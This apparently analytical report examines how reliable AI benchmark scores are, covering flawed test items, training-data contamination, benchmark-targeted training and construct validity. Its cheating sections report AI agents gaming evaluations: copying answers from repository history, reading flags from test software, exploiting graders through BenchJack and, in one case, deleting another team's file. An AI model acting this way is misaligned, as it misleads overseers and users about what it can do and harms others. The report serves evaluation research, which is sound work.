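Defects that lower scores outnumber those that raise them by 403 to 56. Without the grading and environment category, which includes most of the small repairs, the ratio is still almost three to one.

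The way auditors search probably exaggerates this imbalance. OpenAI chose its 138 items from a model's failures, and one of the two audits behind the SWE-Bench Pro revision examined failed runs to see whether the model or the item caused the failure. Examining failures is more likely to reveal overly strict tests than weak ones, because weak tests let wrong solutions pass and auditors have no obvious reason to investigate a pass.

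Researchers who did investigate passes found tests that accept wrong patches, which raises scores. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and found 26 items whose original tests were insufficient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, used a language model to write wrong patches plausible enough to pass the existing tests, then to write new tests that would catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 items. The researchers then retested 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading systems, and 2,184 failed. The average score fell by 14.6 points, and the top system's fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

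Aggarwal and Hu ran the opposite experiment, loosening tests to see which failed patches would pass. They used two language models to check, from each item's description and tests, whether every reasonable fix would pass, and flagged an item only if both models' answers were no. This method flagged 117 items in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). On a separate set of items, it flagged 89% of those that human reviewers had called overly strict and 4% of those known to be fine.

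The researchers then used a language model to loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only those tests. This time, 61% passed. Counting these patches as correct would add between 33 and 60 solved items to each of the top 30 systems' scores, or up to 12 percentage points.

Aggarwal and Hu note that this gain is an upper bound, because loosening a fair test also lets some wrong patches through. To measure this effect, they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. Most of the newly passing patches came from five items. In four of those items, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

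The estimated errors from strict and weak tests are similar in size and push scores in opposite directions. Subtracting one from the other would be unwise because the two experiments used different lists of leading systems and drew the line between strict and weak tests in different places.

In one item that *SWE-ABS* strengthened, the issue calls for Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The original tests use only text passwords. A new test uses a number, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the number to text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, since the original fix did the conversion. But the issue, at least as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so someone applying Aggarwal and Hu's standard might call the new test overly strict. Overall, SWE-bench Verified scores could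 be either too high or too low.

### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Question-and-answer benchmarks can have wrong answer keys, which usually lower scores, and lower those of strong models the most. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong on a test with four options per question. A model that knows every answer scores 95%, while one that guesses at random still averages 25%.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used this kind of pattern to find suspicious questions without reading them first. They begin with an assumption that people make whenever they report a single average score, namely that the average captures all that the answers reveal about a model's ability. If that is true, and a model's answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the chance that it passes a question must follow

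P(pass) = σ(θ − z)

where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and σ is the same S-curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. For every question, the chance of passing then rises with ability. If two quantities both rise with ability, they can't be negatively correlated across models, so neither can the results on any two questions. A question that correlates negatively with the rest, because weaker models pass it more often than stronger ones, breaks the rule. A wrong answer key can easily have this effect.

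The Stanford team applied the method to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models on each. For each benchmark, reviewers with relevant expertise checked the 50 questions with the most suspicious correlations. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 (84%).

Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article about the research, describes the 84% as a result across all nine benchmarks, but in the paper it is the highest of nine results. The article also reports that as many as one benchmark in twenty is invalid, while the paper's 5% refers to questions in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Reviewers saw only the questions that already looked wrong, so the 84% isn't an error rate for any benchmark.

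The confirmed flaws included a scanning error in a Thai exam, where software misread the numeral seven in the original paper as a three, which removed the correct answer from the options. Some medical questions referred to a missing photograph or chart. Unlike most of the other flaws, one in a safety question rewarded misunderstanding. The question used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds did better.

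The grader can also be wrong when the question and answer key are fine. On a GSM8K question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong. When the team examined the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 had a problem, and 93% of those were grading problems. These errors came from the particular software that ran the test, so they may not affect GSM8K scores produced with other software.

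This method can miss broken questions and flag sound ones. If every model fails a question, the results don't vary and there is no correlation to calculate, so an impossible question can go undetected. Models built from similar data may also share the same mistakes. And if a benchmark really tests several abilities, a sound question about an unusual one could look suspicious, so the dispute over one factor or several matters here too. Truong and colleagues therefore use the statistics to choose questions for people to read, and don't treat a flag as proof that a question is broken.

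### Auditing thousands of items with AI

Language models have made it cheap to check every item. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare each item's instructions, reference solution, grading script and computing environment. The creators of ScienceAgentBench confirmed 12 defects that this audit found in their benchmark, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that annotators and nine subject experts had already checked. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a benchmark know their solutions too well to notice what the instructions leave out. Auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks from another benchmark with five models cost less than $15.

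Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used a similar approach on 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). Their AI auditor reported a major flaw in 25.7% of the items and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Roughly, an item has a major flaw if a competent person couldn't work out from the instructions alone what the grader would accept, or if the grader doesn't fairly check what the instructions ask for.

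The rate of major flaws was 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding, but over 40% in both medicine and safety. It also varied widely between well-known benchmarks. The auditor flagged 5 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond and none of 60 from the AIME, a school mathematics competition. It flagged 137 of the 500 questions it sampled from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

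People who reviewed 56 of the auditor's major findings from prominent benchmarks fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate held for all its major findings, the share of items with a confirmed major flaw would drop from 25.7% to about 19%. But the auditor also misses flaws. In a separate check on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it could also read records of models' attempts, it found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had independently decided to fix. The average also includes many academic benchmarks that the researchers selected without regard to how widely people use them, so it shouldn't be applied to any particular benchmark.

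Results for the two SWE benchmarks show how much the count depends on the method.

| Audit | What it counted | SWE-bench Verified (500 items) | SWE-Bench Pro (731 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Serious flaws, among preselected items | about 82 (16%) | 200–249 (27–34%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Overly strict tests | 117 (23%) | 258 (35%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Major flaws visible in the item's files | 21 (4%) | 85 (12%) |
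| Yu and colleagues (*UTBoost*) | Weak tests | 26 (5%) | not audited |
| Yu and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*) | Items whose tests they could strengthen | 251 (50%) | sample only |
| Dan and colleagues | Items repaired or discarded for any reason | not audited | 480 (66%) |

Estimates of the share of broken items in SWE-bench Verified range from 4% to 50%. Much of this range reflects different definitions, since tests that could be stronger have not necessarily graded any patch wrongly. OpenAI, Aggarwal and Hu, and Wang and colleagues all found a higher share in SWE-Bench Pro, which was meant to improve on Verified. *SWE-ABS* found that the tests could be strengthened for a similar share of items in both benchmarks, judging by a sample of 150 items from SWE-Bench Pro.

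### Do corrections change the rankings?

Correcting items reorders leaderboards. The *UTBoost* corrections, which also fixed faults in how the grader read test results, changed the rank of about a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified entries. The stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* moved the top system down to fifth. If all the patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct, 28 of the top 30 systems would change rank, by up to ten places.

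When Wang and colleagues removed every item with a major or minor flaw from SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but one system rose from fifteenth to seventh and another dropped from fifth to thirteenth. These shifts look larger than they are because the two systems had originally been only two points apart, which is within the noise for a test of 500 items.

In that experiment, the corrections raised the scores of the 15 leading systems by 10.7 to 13.2 points. The size of the gain is uncertain, because removing items that models tend to fail would raise scores even if some of those items were merely hard. But the gains differed by at most 2.5 points, so the corrections changed the level of the scores far more than they changed the gaps between systems.

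Differences of a few points matter much more on a saturated benchmark, where the best models fail so few items that a handful of grading errors can determine their ranking. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from 2025, ranked third from last among the models compared, but rose to second after reviewers removed or corrected the faulty questions.

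## How much do scores gain from exposure to the test and from cheating?

Broken items can push a score up or down, but exposure to the test and cheating almost always push it up. Exposure comes in two forms. *Contamination* means that a benchmark's items or answers are in a model's training data. *Benchmark-targeted training* means that developers train a model on tasks like those in a benchmark, without using the actual items. Cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*, happens during the test, when a model gets a passing grade without doing the task as intended. Some models gain far more points in these ways than others, and some of the points gained reflect real ability.

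### How test items get into training data

Developers train language models on text from the public internet, where most benchmarks also appear. SWE-bench items are especially exposed because the original fixes, along with discussions and release notes about them, were online before the benchmark existed.

Developers can search their training data for word-for-word copies of test items and delete them. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures cheating by AI agents on machine-learning tasks, reviews research showing that such searches miss paraphrased items, as well as datasets derived from a benchmark without copying its wording.

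A more thorough check compares meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and overlaps in meaning. That is manageable for 1,535 tasks but much harder for the enormous collections of text that developers use in the main phase of training. Outsiders can rarely check this text at all, because most developers keep it private.

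### OpenAI's memorisation probe

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it also looked for signs that models had been exposed to the answers. It had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new Django parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had information from Django's release notes.

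OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models: the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each SWE-bench Verified item, GPT-5 received the ID, the description, the original fix and the hidden tests, and had 15 turns to get details from the other model. It could rephrase its questions, change the model's general instructions or write the opening words of the reply. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, another judge checked the strong cases for hints. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

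All three models reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. Given an item's ID and a fragment of its description, GPT-5.2 supplied the fix, including the exact condition the original programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in an item from Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment in the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the changed lines of code from an item's ID alone.

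This is strong evidence that the models had seen at least some items and fixes in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI didn't publish the number of items each model had memorised, and a detail that a model reveals after many turns of questioning might not affect an ordinary attempt. OpenAI also reports evidence that models do better on items they have seen, but doesn't say by how much.

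The closest thing to an estimate comes from the 31 near-impossible items, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The true gain could be less than 6.2 points if GPT-5.2 passed some of these items by guessing well, or more if memory also helped it on ordinary items. The `edit_only` case is debatable, because a programmer who follows Django closely might also know about the parameter.

The probe does not show whether contamination favoured any of the three companies. OpenAI acknowledges that the models differ in ability, and without counts for each model, nobody can compare them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found far fewer cases, which were also milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

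### Old questions and new ones

Researchers can estimate the gain from contamination more directly by writing new items that are as difficult as the old ones. A model that has memorised the old items should do worse on the new ones. The best-known early example is GSM1k, a set of school arithmetic questions written in 2024 to match GSM8K. Some families of models scored clearly lower on the new questions, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. GSM8K scores were therefore more inflated for some developers' models than for others.

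A much larger gap has appeared in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on OpenAI's release figures. The training data may have included public write-ups, which often exist for past vulnerabilities. But the 61-point drop measures contamination only if the rebuilt benchmark is equally hard, and it may well be harder.

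In any comparison between old and new items, a difference in difficulty can look like an effect of exposure. If the new items are five points harder, a model that has never seen the old ones will still drop five points. Comparing the drops of several models is more reliable, because a change in difficulty should affect models of similar ability in roughly the same way. A model that drops much further than comparable models has probably seen the old items or trained heavily on similar ones.

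### Practice on the type of test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) estimated how much models gain from training on questions similar to the test's. It tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer examples to the main training text. They then compared newer and older models at equal training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training, using the equation

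A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is the model's accuracy, C is its compute and r is the score from random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches a threshold c, then rises at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The newer models might have been better in general or might have had more practice. To find out, the researchers gave all 56 models the same additional training. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

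As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately produced a similar advantage. They gave the practice material to one set of older models and left an identical set without it. The practised set scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. After both sets had further practice, the difference was less than a point.

Two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), helped to separate practice from memorisation. They are usually scored without showing the model the options. Its answer is whichever of the four options it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In this format, the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably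 become better at handling the multiple-choice format.

| Test | Gap between newer and older models (points) | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers removed the answer options, so these models didn't necessarily know more than the older ones. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because practice on 600,000 mathematics examples may well teach a model to solve arithmetic problems. If so, the 19-point gap was a real difference in ability that a little extra training could close.

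Practice also affected which models looked best. At first, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 and Pythia on both tests, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. After equal practice, scores in all three families depended on compute in much the same way. Someone who chose Qwen 1.5 for its scores and then trained it further for a particular job might have gained nothing by the choice.

These models are old and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the 7 and 19 points don't apply to current models. But the researchers found similar effects on five harder benchmarks, including GPQA, and among another 36 models trained to follow instructions or hold conversations.

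### Training tasks chosen with benchmarks in mind

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the grades it gets. In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, suggested that this is partly because of how developers choose the training tasks.

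Sutskever argued that developers have little to choose in the earlier phase of training, because they use all the text they can get. In reinforcement learning they have to choose from a huge range of possible tasks, and he had heard that every company has a team producing new ones. A team that wants impressive results on release day will ask which tasks would help, and so take inspiration from the benchmarks, perhaps inadvertently. This would matter less if skills learned on one kind of task carried over well to others, but he thinks that models generalise much worse than people do, so their scores can overstate their usefulness.

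Sutskever illustrated the point with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student but with even more practice, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He offered this as a possible explanation and gave no measurements.

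One reply is that practising a task builds real ability at it. The student with 10,000 hours of practice really can win programming competitions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. The researchers consider training on the type of test acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and would rather give every model the same preparation than try to forbid it.

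Some experimental evidence supports this reply. *Skill2Env* (2026) generated practice tasks for AI agents and trained a model on them. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose under all four harnesses tested, so it had learned more than how to work with one harness. But the benchmark was the same each time, so the results don't show how far the improvement extends to other kinds of work.

Patel drew two possible lessons from Sutskever's argument. Developers could train models on a wider range of tasks, so that they practise good judgement about software as well as solving competition problems. Or developers could look for training methods that help models apply what they learn on one task to others. Training on a wider range would make scores on many benchmarks more accurate measures of ability at the tasks covered, but would leave doubts about other tasks.

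Benchmark-targeted training therefore weakens broad claims about a model more than narrow ones. A model that scores 80% after heavy training of this kind can probably do other tasks of the same type, but its score is a weaker guide to unfamiliar tasks than the same score from a model without that training. It can also outrank a more versatile model whose developer prepared less. The size of the effect among today's leading models is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues' test for such tuning used too few benchmarks to settle it.

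### Passing without doing any of the work

In agentic benchmarks, a model can often run programs and change files, and can sometimes search the internet. It could use these abilities to find the answer or interfere with the grader.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, tested how much a model could gain this way. They built BenchJack, a system in which an AI coding agent looks for weaknesses in a benchmark and writes a program that exploits them to score as high as possible. The program may use only information and actions that a model would have in a normal run. They applied BenchJack to ten widely used benchmarks of software work, web browsing and computer use, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task.

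BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws. Many affected only one item, but a basic design mistake could expose the whole benchmark to cheating. In several cases, the model worked in the same environment as the grader and could affect how the grader ran. Some graders accepted results that the model could alter, and other benchmarks left the answers where the model could access them.

Repairs helped only when the underlying design was sound. After one round of patches, nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of exploitable items fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, further rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two. Most of the others would need a redesign that separates the model from the grader.

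A program built to cheat shows how high a false score could go. The actual effect of cheating on scores depends on how often ordinary models cheat, and the evidence for that is in records of their runs.

### Copied answers in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro originally supplied each project with its complete history of changes, including the fix that the model was supposed to write, so a model could look up the fix and copy it. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, which offers a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, found that Claude models sometimes did this. Datacurve flagged over 12% of runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

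The problem had already arisen on the original SWE-bench. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model, reported a score of 81.4%. According to Wang and colleagues, who developed BenchJack, the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, although it might have solved some of those items if copying had been impossible.

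In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its Coding Agent Index, because models could copy the answers, with another benchmark, DeepSWE. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, rose from 65 points to 76. It passed Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73 points in Anthropic's agent Claude Code, while Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 77.

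Cheating may have distorted the old ranking, but the new one doesn't show by how much. Blocking a shortcut can only lower a model's score, so it can't explain why GPT-5.5 gained 11 points. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests, so almost any replacement would have raised its score. The two benchmarks also differ in content. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE as 113 problems drawn from private code, with brief prompts, whereas SWE-Bench Pro gives detailed instructions. Running the same models on the same problems, with and without the project history, would isolate the effect of copying.

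The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has closed the loophole in its own copy of SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that this copy hides the project history until grading begins and blocks access to GitHub, protections the official version may still lack. Published scores on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore come from tests that differ in whether the model could look up the answers. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index again, and the current version, described in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, includes neither SWE-Bench Pro nor DeepSWE.

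### How much cheating adds to scores

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating raised the scores of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Each model had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Kouremetis audited every run. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the flag from the testing software. Without the passes that involved cheating, the average pass rate was 26.1%. For some models, the full pass rate was up to five times the honest rate.

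The difference of about 15 points is the most that cheating could have added on average. A model that looked up an answer might have found it honestly without search, so the honest rate probably understates what the models could do.

Kouremetis mentions two other audits of cybersecurity tests that found far less cheating. NIST found it in 0.3% of records from a benchmark called Cybench, and another team found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The estimates depend partly on what counts as cheating. Kouremetis measured a cheating rate of 33.0% before he told the models not to search for solutions. The rate fell to 8.5% when he listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more in response to the instructions.

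A few cheated passes can greatly change a measurement that depends heavily on a small number of difficult tasks. METR (2026) found this when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheated runs were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. Even the lowest has a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours, and leaving out the cheated runs removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

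All these figures also depend on detecting the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to review runs from its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat. It treats the detected rates as lower bounds because the reviewer can miss cases. The study covered five models with 475 runs each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Asking the models helped little, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

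AISI's rates include failed attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how much cheating inflates scores. AISI also checks runs by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has raised them. Careful testers can evidently remove much of the inflation, but the work is slow. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. This measures how readily a model cheats more reliably than human or AI judges do, but it doesn't detect other shortcuts.

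### Why unequal cheating can change a ranking

Models differ enormously in how often they cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, published results for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. A selection of the results shows the range:

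| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These percentages don't measure how many points cheating adds to a benchmark score. Gray Swan's definition also covers crossing boundaries that have nothing to do with a grader. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The benefit from cheating also depends on how many usable shortcuts a benchmark contains, so even Gemini 3.8 Flash would gain nothing on a secure one.

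A simple calculation shows how such differences could affect a ranking. Suppose a model can honestly solve a share p of the items, and on each of the remaining items it has a chance k of trying a shortcut and succeeding. Its score is then

score = p + (1 − p)k

Suppose model A solves 60% of the items honestly and model B solves 50%. If k is 0.3 for both, A scores 72% and B scores 65%. Both scores are too high and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but A is still ahead. If k is 0.01 for A and 0.3 for B, A scores about 60% and B still scores 65%, so the weaker model scores higher. If A never cheats, B scores higher whenever B's k exceeds 0.2.

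Counting cheated runs as failures prevents B from winning this way but can penalise it too much. Suppose B cheats on 30% of all its runs, including some on items it could have solved. Its honest passes drop from 50% to 35%, and it appears 25 points behind A when the real difference is 10. Removing the shortcuts before the test avoids both errors.

Averaging over many benchmarks would not remove B's advantage if many of them had weak graders and B cheated readily on all of them. AISI found no clear trend between cheating and capability, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models, so testers can't assume that the most capable models cheat most or least. Cheating rates also vary among one company's models, as the three Gemini models show, and they may change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate METR had detected in any public model by June 2026, while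 its later GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure the improvement, but they are a reason to check each new model instead of applying a fixed discount to a developer's scores.

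## Do benchmarks test the abilities they are named after?

A benchmark's scores would mislead people if its items tested a different ability from the one it is named after, even if no items were broken, no answers had leaked and models could not cheat. For example, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, class GPQA-Diamond as a test of reasoning and knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. A model might do well by reasoning through each problem, by remembering a great deal of science, or by noticing which options are implausible. The score would be the same, but how well the model could be expected to do other work would depend on which method it used.

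A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists have developed three main accounts of how to establish construct validity, and each requires different evidence to show that GPQA-Diamond measures reasoning.

### Fitting a network of relations

An employer who gives applicants a puzzle with wooden blocks can validate the test by comparing their scores with their later performance at work, without needing to know what the puzzle measures. Tests of anxiety and intelligence are harder to validate, because no single outcome settles how anxious or intelligent someone is. *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* (Kindel, 2022) traces the modern idea of construct validity to a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked on this problem from 1950 to 1954. Its chair, Lee Cronbach, and another member, Paul Meehl, then explained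 the idea at length.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. More evidence can distinguish the two. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense each student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety then explains the results much better than ambition does.

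On this account, a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of laws or regularities that connect it to other constructs and to observable behaviour. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores match the network's predictions.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that this account suits language models best. Its example of a network comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human cognitive abilities. In this theory, reasoning is a broad ability that covers narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism or planning several steps ahead. People who are good at reasoning also tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Freiesleben expects no relationship between reasoning and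 emotional intelligence.

A developer who followed his advice would write separate tests for each of the narrow tasks, combine them into a reasoning score, and check that score against tests of working memory and emotional intelligence. GPQA-Diamond wasn't built this way, but researchers could still check whether its scores correlate strongly with sequence and syllogism tests and less strongly with tests of factual recall.

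The strong correlations that the theory predicts would be easy to find and would prove little, because even benchmarks in different subjects tend to correlate. GPQA-Diamond would probably correlate with a syllogism test whether it measured reasoning, scientific knowledge or something that increases with model size. Low correlations where the theory predicts them are much better evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough bounds on how much a test measures the intended ability. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores comes from something other than creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, they tentatively estimate that creativity accounts for at least 0.60²,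 or 36%. Creativity's share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

The same calculation works for GPQA-Diamond, but only if researchers define reasoning as independent of recall. If its scores correlated at 0.7 with a test of pure recall, at least 49% of the variation between models would then come from something other than reasoning. Someone who thinks that reasoning about chemistry includes knowing chemistry would reject that definition, and therefore the 49% figure.

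Cronbach and Meehl also recommend examining the effects of coaching. If coaching raises both a pupil's test score and their performance at school, the test may well measure intellectual ability. If it raises only the test score, the test is a poor measure of that ability. By this standard, MMLU is a doubtful measure of knowledge, because in experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models' lead over older ones depended on the answer options.

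Freiesleben points out that networks should be easier to build for models than for people, because it takes little effort to run hundreds of tests on a model. But an unexpected correlation could mean that the test is bad, that the theory is wrong, or both, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

### Supporting a claim

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give to test scores and the decisions they base on them, not to the test itself. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, develops this into a procedure. A tester states what they want to conclude from a score, sets out the inferences and assumptions behind that conclusion, and checks how plausible each one is. More ambitious claims tend to be more useful, but they need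 more support.

Several claims of increasing ambition could rest on a score of 90% on GPQA-Diamond:

| Claim about the model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It answered 90% of these questions correctly | A sound answer key and grader |
| It would answer about 90% of similar questions | Items that represent such questions, and that the model hasn't memorised |
| It can answer graduate-level science questions without being given options | Results on open-ended questions |
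| It reasons well | Signs that the questions require reasoning, and results from other kinds of reasoning |

According to Baack and colleagues, GPQA was created for experiments in *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems whose answers the supervisor can't easily check. These experiments need questions that experts can answer and other people can't, even with internet access. GPQA can be well suited to that purpose even if its scores aren't a good measure of reasoning.

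Messick describes two ways an interpretation can go wrong. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out important parts of the ability. GPQA-Diamond has no questions about law, everyday planning or historical evidence, all of which call for reasoning. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the scores depend partly on something other than the ability. A science exam full of difficult prose can be too hard for some test-takers, and a reading test can be too easy for pupils who already know the passage. Similarly, a strict answer format can lower a model's GPQA-Diamond score, and options that are easy to rule out can raise it.

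Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on what the test is claimed to measure. Knowledge of chemistry is irrelevant to a test of general reasoning but essential to a test of scientific problem-solving. Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is often contentious, and gives the example of skill at communicating mathematical ideas. This skill may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power".

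He also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Critics thought this made the concept too broad to be practical. Shepard (2016) replies that Kane's procedure solves this problem by helping testers set priorities. Freiesleben objects instead that an account centred on the use of scores offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. This objection seems fair for the last claim in the table but matters much less for the others, which hardly depend on a theory of reasoning.

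### Causing the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, propose a simpler and stricter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. GPQA-Diamond would measure reasoning in this sense only if models had an ability to reason and stronger models scored higher because they had more of it.

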